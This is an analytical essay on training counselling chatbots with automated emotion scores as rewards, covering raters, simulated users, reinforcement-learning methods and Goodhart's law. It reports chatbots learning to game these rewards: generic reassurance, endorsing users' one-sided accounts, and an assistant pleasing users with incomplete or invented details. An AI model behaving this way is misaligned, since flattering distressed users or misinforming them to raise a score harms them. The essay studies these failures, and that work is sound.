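# Automated emotion scores as training targets for counselling chatbots

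## What emotion scores measure and what good support means

Emotional-support chatbots talk with people about what troubles them, such as a breakup, a bad month at work, grief, or sometimes thoughts of suicide. Most now run on large language models, a kind of AI that learns to write replies from very large amounts of text. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that more than one in eight adolescents and young adults in the United States, and nearly a quarter of adults, use such models for mental health support. Nobody can read that many conversations, so developers often use a program to grade them. The program produces an emotion score, a number for how a person feels or how empathetic a reply is. Developers use these scores to compare chatbots and, increasingly, as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the number a model is trained to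 increase.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister skipped her birthday dinner and has never cared about her, and that she is done with her sister. One chatbot replies, "That's so hurtful. You deserve better than a sister who treats you like this." The woman answers, "Thank you. I knew it wasn't just me." Another chatbot replies, "That sounds painful, and of course you were hurt. Did she say why she didn't come?" The woman answers, "No. I haven't asked her." A program that scores the mood of her next message would rate the first reply much higher. The rubric in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) would rate the second higher, because it gives its lowest mark for "balanced emotional support" to a supporter who takes the seeker's side unconditionally and reinforces a one-sided judgment.

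Both replies offer emotional validation, which means telling a person that their feelings are understandable. Only the reassuring one offers endorsement, which means agreeing with the person's account of events or of who is at fault. The two are easy to confuse because both sound warm. Chi and colleagues had two language models rate 8,930 replies to Reddit posts for comfort, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsement. Comfort and endorsement were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04. Replies became more comforting when the researchers told the chatbot to act as either a close friend or a licensed therapist, but endorsement increased with the friend instruction and decreased with the therapist instruction. So even an accurate comfort score doesn't show whether the chatbot has also endorsed the person's account.

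### What the number refers to

An emotion score may measure the feeling that a user's words express. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used such a score to study conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. The instructions to the rating program, printed in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), are to ignore the subject and rate only the tone. They give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a sentence to rate as positive. That rating is defensible as a measure of tone but would be alarming as a measure of how someone is doing. Anthropic states that its analysis captures expressed language, not emotional states.

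Other scores are meant to measure the feeling behind the words. "I haven't asked her" expresses very little emotion, though a reader might infer doubt or shame from it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders make such inferences. In the study, 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, and other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the users' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models came closer to the users' labels than the human outsiders did on most emotions, which counts in favour of automated scoring, although the human standard was low.

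A score may also describe the feelings of a simulated user, a language model that plays a person seeking support. In this case, a model plays the woman with the sister, and the score is the model's estimate of how such a woman would feel rather than a measure of a real person's mood.

Finally, many scores rate only the reply, by its warmth or the understanding it conveys, so a reply can get full marks for warmth even if the user feels no better. Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, distinguish the empathy an observer perceives in a conversation from any empathy a speaker actually has, and their scale measures only perceived empathy. They also found no widely accepted method of measuring it, so it is usually impossible to establish which of two chatbots conveys more empathy.

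### How the four kinds of automated rater work

The oldest kind of automated rater is a word list. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), compares each word of a text with more than 100 dictionaries and reports the percentage of words that match each one. If 50 words in a 1,000-word speech are in the positive-emotion dictionary, the speech scores 5.0%. LIWC's *How It Works* acknowledges that "mad" counts as anger even in "he's mad for her", and relies on such errors averaging out over long texts. It advises scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words, and many chat messages are shorter than that. One matching word in the woman's eight-word thank-you would give a score of 12.5%. When Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, checked the program's coding by hand on posts from eight users, precision for some categories fell as low as 49.6%,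 meaning that about half of what the program flagged did not belong in the category. Recall fell as low as 41.7%, meaning that the program missed more than half of what it should have flagged.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced EPITOME, a widely used scheme that scores three parts of a reply: an emotional reaction, an interpretation of what the seeker feels, and an exploration of what the seeker has left unsaid. Each is scored 0 for absent, 1 for weak or 2 for strong. "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction. A classifier can pick up phrasing that no word list would contain, but it may also learn shortcuts. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) reports an earlier finding that such models tend to ignore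 what the seeker said. If so, "I understand how you feel" would get much the same score whatever it answered. The data behind standard sentiment models also do not adequately represent people with mental health conditions, according to *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* (2024).

A language model acting as judge needs no special training, only written instructions. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) tells its judge to mark the supporter's latest message from 1 to 5 on each criterion, to use earlier messages only as context, and to disregard length. The method is attractive because a developer can ask for a score on almost anything, but what the score measures depends on the wording. Anthropic's judge has to call the sentence about peace and death positive, whereas a judge instructed to look for risk should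 flag it. A judge may also be tested on text unlike what it will eventually score. Anthropic checked its sentiment judge on film reviews and tweets, neither of which is much like a person in distress talking to a helper. It was right 92.4% of the time on the reviews and 67.6% of the time on the tweets, where it had three options to choose from.

The most elaborate rater is the simulated user, which can react to a conversation as it unfolds, unlike a judge that marks one message. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a language model receives a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation, a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent, and a starting emotion score. After each reply from the chatbot, the model reasons about how the character would react, revises the score based on the conversation so far and the previous score,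 and writes the character's next message. The final score is the chatbot's grade. Across 18 chatbots, the averages ranged from 19.1 to 79.9, a much wider spread than on a leaderboard of general quality.

Before the conversation starts, a language model writes rules for how the character will react to different kinds of reply. The rules might have the woman brighten whenever someone agrees with her about her sister, or soften at a well-placed question, and whichever reply they favour will raise the score. The simulated user therefore builds in assumptions about what good support is, and a developer who uses its score as a training target is training the chatbot to meet them.

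### Relief, support quality and wellbeing

A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Someone helping a person in distress might aim for relief in the moment, support quality or wellbeing. Relief in the moment is how the person feels during the conversation and just after it. Support quality is how well the conversation serves the person's needs by professional standards, whether or not it pleases them. Wellbeing is how the person's life goes afterwards, judged by their symptoms, daily functioning, relationships and own reports over time.

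According to a psychological model described in *As Strong as We Are United*, a study of women with breast cancer, comfort and emotional validation work best soon after a bad event and bring temporary relief. That relief is worth having, but in this model, a listener can reduce the event's lasting impact only by helping the person rethink what it means.

Lists of criteria for good support tend to cover much more than mood. *EMPATH* (2026), a test for emotional-support chatbots, has 19 scores. These include whether the chatbot notices a crisis, whether it gives the right local crisis resources, and whether it avoids both sycophancy (deferring to users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and unhealthy dependency. *EmoHarbor* (2026) focuses more on the user's experience. It scores mood improvement and engagement, which includes whether the chatbot encourages the user to keep talking.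 When the user is lonely, it may be hard for a chatbot to score well on both engagement and avoiding dependency.

Feeling better is part of wellbeing on any sensible account, and all of it on some. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured wellbeing at two points in time by averaging answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Feelings make up a third of that measure, or half if loneliness counts as a feeling. Philosophical hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. On their view, an accurate emotion score measures exactly what matters, but only for the minutes it covers, so a hedonist should also ask about the following month. Other philosophers also count things that even a lifetime of mood scores could miss, such as having real friendships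 or not being deceived about one's situation. For example, if the sister was in hospital that evening, the woman who cuts her off may be worse off even though she feels better.

Counselling also sometimes works through discomfort. A client who fears buses may have to ride one, and the anxiety of the ride is part of the treatment. Talking about a loss can hurt more than avoiding it. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) mentions research in which disclosing emotions raised distress and heart rate at the time but improved wellbeing later. Therapy records allow a more direct test of this pattern. A drop in mood therefore does not show that a reply was bad, but distress is not a sign of good counselling either, since a cold or clumsy reply also hurts.

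A more demanding reply need not bring less relief. Batenburg and Das asked 115 people, most of them students, to write for 15 minutes about a stressful event. Some then read a note, supposedly from another participant, that said the experience must have been intense and that the sender understood. Others read a note that praised how they had dealt with the event and spoke of learning from it, and the rest got no note. Readers found the two notes equally supportive, pleasant and appropriate (3.21 and 3.17 out of 5). Yet among those who had written about their deepest emotions, negative feeling averaged 1.64 after the note about learning, 2.35 after the comforting note and 2.19 after no note, so the comforting note had no measurable benefit. The experiment tested only one pair of messages and measured feelings within minutes, so it would be rash to conclude much from it. The note about learning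 also contained a compliment, which may explain part of its effect. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people's approval of a reply shows how it affects them.

### Reliability and validity

The standard questions psychologists ask of any measure apply to emotion scores with little adjustment. One is whether the measure is reliable, meaning that a repeat measurement or a different rater gives about the same answer. If two supervisors independently give a counsellor the same mark for empathy in a recorded session, their marks are reliable, even if both mistake politeness for empathy. Zhang and colleagues tested reliability by having four different language models play the simulated users. The resulting rankings of ten chatbots agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on which model plays the users, but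 the models learned from similar text and could share the same errors about how people react.

Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the concept in its name. A scale for counsellors' empathy would lack it if the scale measured how often they used the word "feel". In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found a subtler problem in a nine-question questionnaire. Six questions cover whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and the other three cover support and effort. For eight of the nine questions, experts' answers to the others predicted more than 90% of the variation. The experts may well have been recording a single favourable impression under several names, and nine scores from such a questionnaire contain much less information than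 they appear to.

The simulated user raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that its emotion score correlates at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. But DeepSeek-V3, the language model that played the users by default, also filled in the questionnaire, using the inner thoughts it had written for them. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Their check with people is more persuasive. Four annotators read 100 dialogue contexts and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall, and on average they agreed with the simulation 85.3% of the time. But this check measures what onlookers expect a person to feel, which may differ from what the person feels.

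Criterion validity is the extent to which a score tracks an outside measure that matters in its own right. In counselling, that measure could be the client's own report at the end of the session or a symptom questionnaire six weeks later, and a score might track one but not the other. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared the output of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' reports of their own feelings, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For unscripted monologues, the models scored about 0.3 on how pleasant or unpleasant the speakers felt and close to 0 on how calm or agitated they were. When the content was personally significant to the speaker, the match on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. This is encouraging for counselling, where most of the content is personal, but a model that cannot tell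 calm from agitation could miss panic. Word lists look weaker. In Batenburg and Das's experiment, the share of negative-emotion words in what people wrote correlated at only 0.14 with the negative feelings they reported shortly afterwards, though most of them had received a supportive note in between.

A score that passes such tests may stop passing them once training begins, because the chatbot may learn to give replies that raise the score without helping anyone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. How fast this happens is partly a mathematical question.

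### Turning a conversation into one number

Most of these raters score every message, and someone has to summarize the scores. For example, a program might score the user's mood from 0 to 100 at four points in each of two conversations, giving 40, 70, 75 and 75 in conversation A and 40, 35, 50 and 80 in conversation B.

| | Scores | Mean | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 40, 70, 75, 75 | 65 | 75 |
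| Conversation B | 40, 35, 50, 80 | 51.25 | 80 |

A has the higher mean, and B has the higher final score. Zhang and colleagues judge a chatbot by the final score, while Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, start from the mean and add measures of how mood changes from one message to the next, because the mean hides those changes. Choosing between the two scores implies a view of what support is for. Every uncomfortable minute lowers the mean, including the one in which the woman admits that she has not asked her sister, but discomfort that passes before the conversation ends does not lower the final score.

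A chatbot rewarded for the mean score would also gain by prolonging a pleasant chat. If conversation A continues for five more messages, each scoring 75, its mean rises from 65 to about 70.6, while its final score stays at 75.

A developer could instead score the change from beginning to end, as Anthropic did by comparing each user's first three messages with the last three. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic notes that people often state their problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later, which may explain some of the rise. An average over many conversations can also hide a group that got much worse, but when Anthropic checked for one, it found that the changes clustered around zero, with few large swings in either direction. Such checks can't settle which summary of the scores is right, because that depends on what one wants for the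 user. Tan and colleagues say effective support should move people towards positive moods or keep them there, but a counsellor who had just asked a client a hard question might disagree.

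## How emotion scores become a training reward

A developer who has reduced a conversation to one number can use that number to train the chatbot as well as to grade it. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A language model draws each word or part of a word in a reply from a set of probabilities, so it may answer the same message in many different ways. In training, the model, which researchers call the policy, holds many conversations, and a program gives each one a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the replies in high-reward conversations more probable and those in low-reward conversations less probable, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. The model learns whatever raises the reward, without needing examples of good replies to copy.

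A reward is hard to interpret on its own. If the woman whose sister skipped her birthday dinner ends a conversation with a mood of 70 out of 100, the chatbot may have done well or badly, depending on how other attempts at the same conversation would have turned out. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the usual reward.

The two algorithms that appear most often in this research differ in how they estimate a reply's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward from the conversation so far. It also limits the size of each adjustment, so that one lucky conversation cannot change the policy much. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. It runs several conversations from the same starting point, subtracts the group's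 average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts receive rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, their advantages are about −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. Training then makes every reply in the best attempt more probable, including any clumsy ones.

### The simulated user, step by step

Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, built a simulated user called SAGE to grade chatbots. It can also supply a reward for training them. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used SAGE to train a chatbot and printed the simulator's instructions.

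Each simulated user starts as a character sketch. A language model receives some personality traits and three sentences that someone might say to a friend, then makes up a person to fit them, with a name, an age, a job, hobbies and a way of talking. The model then writes the background: the events in order, who is in conflict with whom, and what the character has already tried. It builds this story and the character's rules for reacting to replies around a hidden intention. Every character has the same open goal of having a heart-to-heart talk.

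Wang and colleagues spread eight hidden intentions almost evenly across 500 training scenarios. In 66 scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 57, the character wants sincere praise for what they did. Two other intentions, with 66 scenarios each, are to get help with self-reflection and to get a critical analysis of what went wrong. The variety is meant to stop the chatbot from exploiting a single preference, and it should make one stock reply less effective. Still, about one scenario in eight directly rewards agreeing with the character, regardless of what happened in the quarrel.

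After each reply, the language model playing the user answers a fixed series of questions about what the chatbot meant, whether the reply served the character's hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. These answers are the character's inner thoughts, and the model uses them to change the emotion score by between −10 and +10. A character at 40 therefore needs at least six successful replies to reach 100. The same thoughts guide the character's next message, which may hint at the hidden intention but must not reveal it. The character responds negatively below 40, leaves the conversation at a very low score, and thanks the chatbot and says goodbye at 100.

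The instructions define the emotion score by "whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". This describes how the conversation is going, which may have little to do with how the character feels about the problem. The woman could reach 100 while still furious with her sister if she enjoyed venting to the chatbot.

### Training on the simulated user's score

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small, freely available language model with no special training in emotional support. They told it that it was chatting with a friend and that its goal was to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". This role is risky, given that Chi and colleagues found more endorsement when a chatbot played a close friend. Each conversation ran for at most ten exchanges, though the paper's list of settings gives the limit as eight. The reward was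 the final emotion score divided by 100, so a conversation that ended at 80 received a reward of 0.8, regardless of what happened earlier.

They trained four versions, using PPO or GRPO, with or without a requirement to write out reasoning before each reply. When a version that had to reason left the reasoning out, it got no reward. They then tested the versions on 100 new emotional-support scenarios and on everyday chats, which were not used in training.

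| Model | Emotional support: average final score | Emotional support: ended below 10 | Everyday chat: average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO without reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

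These are large gains, and Wang and colleagues reported the same rise, from 13.3 to 79.2, when they published the work at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. On emotional support, the best version nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model from Google, but it stayed 21 points behind on everyday chat. Its scores changed little on tests of mathematics (77.8 to 76.6), coding (26.7 to 28.0) and following instructions (70.4 to 68.6). Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no counselling transcripts or human labels.

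It is less clear what the model learned to do. Wang and colleagues report that versions without written reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". Those versions still scored 61.7 and 68.3, so the simulated users must have responded well to a good deal of stock reassurance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when it does not serve the user's hidden intention. However, a language model acting as judge gave the PPO version without reasoning a respectable 3.77 out of 5 for practical suggestions, which is not entirely consistent with the description of its replies as generic.

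In the PPO version with reasoning, replies that Wang and colleagues classify as deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent during training. Praise also increased markedly, while advice stayed rare. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow problem-solving to genuine empathy. But their deep empathy category includes agreeing with the user's view by imagining oneself in the same position, as in their example "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!" The increase may therefore include endorsement of users' views as well as emotional validation.

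A sample conversation in the paper gives some reason to think so. A user reports that their boss cut them off in a meeting and said their idea lacked depth. The trained chatbot calls this unfair and "a loss for everyone", and later describes the user's speaking up as leadership. Over four replies it offers to help with next steps but never asks whether the boss had a point. The user's hidden intention was to receive praise and support, so the replies met the simulator's standard. One conversation can't show how common such replies are, and Wang and colleagues did not measure endorsement separately. They did check another shortcut, writing longer replies. The PPO version with reasoning at first wrote shorter replies than the version without it, and its replies grew longer only after its scores were already higher, so length does not explain the early gains.

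### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call their rewards verifiable. The term is familiar from training on mathematics and programming, where a checker typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one (*ReSyn*, 2026). An incorrect answer gets 0 even if the model argues for it persuasively.

Emotion scores are "verifiable" only in a weaker sense. Wang and colleagues describe each change in the score as following deterministically from explicit reasoning about the character, the conversation and the character's goals. They contrast this with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between replies to predict which reply they would prefer. A reward model's scores are hard to explain, and a chatbot trained on them can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. SAGE does have an advantage, because a developer can read why a character's score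 jumped by 8. But the explanation comes from a language model, which is also a neural network with mistakes to exploit, and it shows only whether the score fits the character. If the character's rules are wrong about people, the score will be wrong even when every step follows from those rules.

The tests do not show whether the rules are right. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. Every measure of empathy in the paper came from a language model, and so did the relationship-inventory ratings that Wang and colleagues cite in support of SAGE. The new test scenarios show that the chatbot had learned more than how to handle 500 particular stories, but not whether it had learned to support people or to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

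The only other simulated user in the 2025 paper was a stricter version run on the same model. It revealed less about itself and responded well only to replies that served its hidden intention. With this user, the best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, which suggests that part of the original gain depended on the user being easy to please. An equivalent chatbot trained with the strict user from the start did worse, scoring 44.7 with that user and 66.4 with the standard one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the strict user gives a weak chatbot too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, making the simulated user harder to please won't necessarily lead to better support.

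Zhang and colleagues found that their ranking of chatbots barely changed when other models played the users, which is somewhat reassuring. But they ranked existing chatbots, so the finding doesn't cover chatbots that have learned during training what a particular simulated user likes. A direct test would train a chatbot with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user, then test it with another company's model in that role or, better still, with people.

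### Scoring the next few messages

A reward based on the final score does not show which replies helped. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) rewarded each reply according to the simulated seeker's next three messages. They trained one version of their chatbot to improve the seeker's mood. After each seeker message, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether the seeker felt worse (−1), felt the same (−0.5), felt better (0.5) or had solved the problem (1). The researchers averaged ten judgments per message to even out variation between them. Six answers of "better", three of "the same" and one of "worse" would give 0.05. The reward for a reply was the sum of the averages for the three messages.

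Kim and colleagues built this version for comparison, because they doubted that positive emotion is a good sign of progress. A sentiment classifier gave a polite "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758, but gave only 0.583 to a message from a seeker who committed to a change but admitted it would not be easy. Their main version therefore rewards expressions of values, the things that matter to a person, such as independence or caring for others. At each point in the conversation, one model picks up to three of 20 values for the chatbot to encourage, and the reward is the number of times those values appear in the seeker's next three messages. "I do want us to be close again" might count as caring, whereas "Thank you. I knew it wasn't just me" probably would not.

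To support the idea, the researchers examined conversations between real people in which the seeker started at the highest level of distress. Seekers whose distress fell most expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 among the others. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they counted a value only when the message containing it was positive in tone. People who feel better write more positive messages, so the count would probably rise with mood even if expressing values had no effect on how people felt.

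The researchers trained both versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method than PPO or GRPO. At each point the chatbot wrote two replies, the researchers continued the conversation from each one with a simulated seeker, and the model learned to prefer the reply with the clearly higher reward. Because the two versions differed mainly in their training reward, comparing them mostly shows the effect of that reward. On a five-point scale of remaining distress, seekers averaged 1.75 with the values version and 1.86 with the mood version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even when GPT-4o-mini compared how well the two versions brought out the seeker's values, neither had a clear lead.

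GPT-4o-mini also simulated the seekers, and its distress ratings correlated at only 0.345 with real seekers' ratings. So either the two rewards produce similar chatbots, or the rater is too crude to detect the difference. Two clinical psychologists from the research team praised the values version for its emotional validation and its attention to the positive side of a seeker's situation, but wanted it to better understand seekers' circumstances and address the obstacles seekers would face.

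### Comparing a reply with its alternatives

Rewards based on mood can also penalize a chatbot for things it can't change. A bereaved person may feel much the same after a kind reply as before it, and on Kim and colleagues' scale the chatbot then loses half a point. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing a reply with others the chatbot could have given at the same moment.

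The researchers call their reward the emotion advantage. The chatbot writes several alternative replies, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive reaction scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. Each reply's reward is its score minus the average for the whole set, divided by the set's standard deviation. This is the GRPO calculation applied to a single reply. If four replies draw one positive, two neutral and one negative reaction, the rewards are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four leave the user equally sad, the researchers discard the set, so the chatbot isn't penalised.

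Feng and colleagues tested the method on assistants that look up information and make bookings, not on counselling. A program can check whether a booking matches what the user asked for, but counselling has no such check. Training a Llama 3.2 model on the emotion reward alone raised the simulated users' average sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404, on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the share of completed tasks fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, and the rate at which replies omitted or invented details rose from 1.50% to 2.19%, so the assistant could apparently please its users with incomplete or false information.

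With Phi-3.5 as the underlying model, the same reward instead raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%, though errors increased there too. Adding a second reward for completing the task also helped. With both rewards, the Llama assistant completed 58.0% of tasks but lost most of the extra sentiment, scoring 0.352. People who used this assistant rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version with neither emotion signals nor reinforcement learning. The difference is small, and Feng and colleagues report no significance test for it. To build a similar safeguard into a counselling chatbot, a developer would first have to find a second reward that measures support quality.

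### Measuring the distance to a goal

The emotion advantage measures effects only one message ahead, but the benefit of a hard question may appear several messages later. In principle, a researcher could simulate every alternative to the end of the conversation, but with four alternatives at each of ten turns, that would take more than a million conversations. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than SAGE, proposes a way to credit delayed effects with less computation.

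The reward builds on EMPA, a framework for evaluating chatbots that represents a user's needs as a point with three coordinates. These are the need for cognitive empathy (roughly, being understood), affective empathy (being comforted) and proactive empathy (being helped forward). When all three are zero, the user needs nothing more. After each reply, a judge estimates how far each coordinate has moved. The reward is the point's straight-line distance from zero before the reply minus its distance after.

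Suppose the woman with the sister starts at 3 for understanding, 4 for comfort and 0 for help, which puts her at a distance of 5. A reply that takes 2 off her need for comfort earns 1.39, while one that takes 2 off her need for understanding earns 0.88. After the comforting reply, the same amount of comfort again would earn only 0.61, while the same amount of understanding would earn 1.37. The kind of reply that earns the most therefore changes during the conversation, even though the formula stays fixed, and a chatbot that only comforts people earns less and less.

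Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose the change in distance as the reward because the distance itself mostly reflects earlier replies. If the distance were the reward, a poor reply late in a good conversation would score well, and an excellent reply to someone in a terrible state would score badly. When later rewards count in full, the rewards over a whole conversation also add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a chatbot can't gain by prolonging a pleasant chat, as it could with an average mood score.

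The training method combines two comparisons to credit delayed effects. The first compares a reply's immediate reward with all the other immediate rewards in a group of conversations that began the same way. The second adds up the rewards from that reply to the end of the conversation and compares the total with the other conversations' totals from the same turn. A question that increases the distance by 1 but leads to a decrease of 3 soon afterwards can still receive credit.

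On EMPA's own test, this training raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, from 68.9 to 84.2. Training the same model with GRPO, which gives each conversation a single reward, raised it only to 73.6. Scores rose much less on two tests of emotional understanding from outside the training environment, from 74.0 to 75.7 on EQ-Bench and from 56.5 to 58.2 on EmoBench. Those tests do not involve long supportive conversations, so the gains may be smaller partly because the tests measure a different skill.

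Unlike RLVER's result, EMPA's shows that the chatbot learned more than how to score well with one language model. EMPA relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to play and judge the users, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a cheaper Qwen model during training, and the improvement carried over to tests with Gemini. Both models applied EMPA's account of what a user needs, so the higher score means better support only if that account is right.

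## When raising a proxy score stops helping

An emotion score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good support a developer wants a chatbot to give. A validity study done before training can only cover the replies that chatbots wrote at the time. The relationship it finds between the score and good support may not hold once a chatbot is trained to raise the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this problem, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

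Regressional effects come from noise. If a program scores 100 replies to the woman whose sister skipped her birthday dinner, the top reply is probably better than average, but its wording probably also happened to suit the program. Its quality will therefore tend to be less impressive than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the goal plus random error and consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

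An extremal effect occurs when selecting for high scores produces replies unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between scores and helpfulness. For example, a little reassurance may help nearly everyone who is upset, but a classifier that has learned this from ordinary conversations may give its highest scores to replies that contain only reassurance.

In the causal variant, the score is correlated with the goal, but raising the score does not advance the goal. People who feel helped often say thank you, so a sentiment score that rises with thanks will be high for many good conversations. But a chatbot that learns to end every reply with "I hope that helped!" may get more thanks from people who feel no better.

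The adversarial variant requires someone with a different goal. If a health service paid chatbot companies for the rise in mood score between a user's first and last messages, a company could have its chatbot open by asking about the worst moment of the week, which would lower the first score and increase the payment. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

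These effects often occur together. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, regressional effects seem the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount a high score accordingly. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the score and the goal may change sharply outside the familiar range of scores.

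### Noise weakens a score but does not reverse it

Suppose a reply's score and its benefit (how much it improves the user's wellbeing) are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear. Suppose too that their correlation is only 0.3. If the score is the benefit plus independent noise, the noise has about ten times the variance of the benefit. A developer has the chatbot write 100 replies to a message and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

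The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws is 5.015 standard deviations, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. The highest is therefore about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average. Each standard deviation of score is worth 0.3 standard deviations of benefit, so the developer gains 0.3 × 2.51, or about 0.75. The same calculation works for other numbers of replies:

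| Replies to choose from | Average top score | Average benefit of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

A perfect measure would have produced the full gain of 2.51, so the noise removes 70% of the possible improvement. But the benefit never falls, however many replies the developer chooses from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a general proof for independent normal noise in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The expected value of the goal rises linearly with the proxy, and the slope is the goal's variance divided by the total variance. In this example the slope is 0.09, which is small but positive.

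The score becomes less informative near the top. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that as one raises a cut-off and looks only at the options above it, the correlation between score and goal approaches zero while the average goal continues to rise. They call this benign. So if a score no longer separates good replies from excellent ones, that doesn't by itself show that training on it does harm.

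If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, however, extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Unless the benefit is heavy-tailed too, the highest scores will mostly go to replies that the program has greatly overrated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal (here, the benefit), score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting ever more strictly for high scores drives the goal to its minimum.

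An emotion score that runs from 0 to 100 can't have unlimited errors, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. But a milder version of the problem remains. If a few bizarre replies get 100 by mistake and good replies rarely get more than 85, training to raise the score will still favour the bizarre ones.

### How a good validity study can precede a bad result

Errors can also be systematic. Suppose that x units of reassurance in a reply raise its score by x but change its benefit by x − x²/4.

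| Reassurance (x) | Score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.25 |

The benefit of reassurance peaks at x = 2 and falls to zero at x = 4. Beyond that, the person would have been better off with no reassurance. For the woman with the sister, x = 1 might be saying "of course you were hurt", and x = 4 might be telling her she is in the right so often that she never calls her sister to ask what happened.

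Suppose researchers run a validity study on an existing chatbot whose replies are spread evenly between 0 and 2. They find a correlation of 0.97 between score and benefit, which is very high for psychological measurement. With the same people and scoring program, they would have found no correlation if the replies were spread evenly from 0 to 4, and a correlation of −0.97 if they were spread from 2 to 4. Training a chatbot on the score gives it no incentive to stop at 2, because the score keeps rising.

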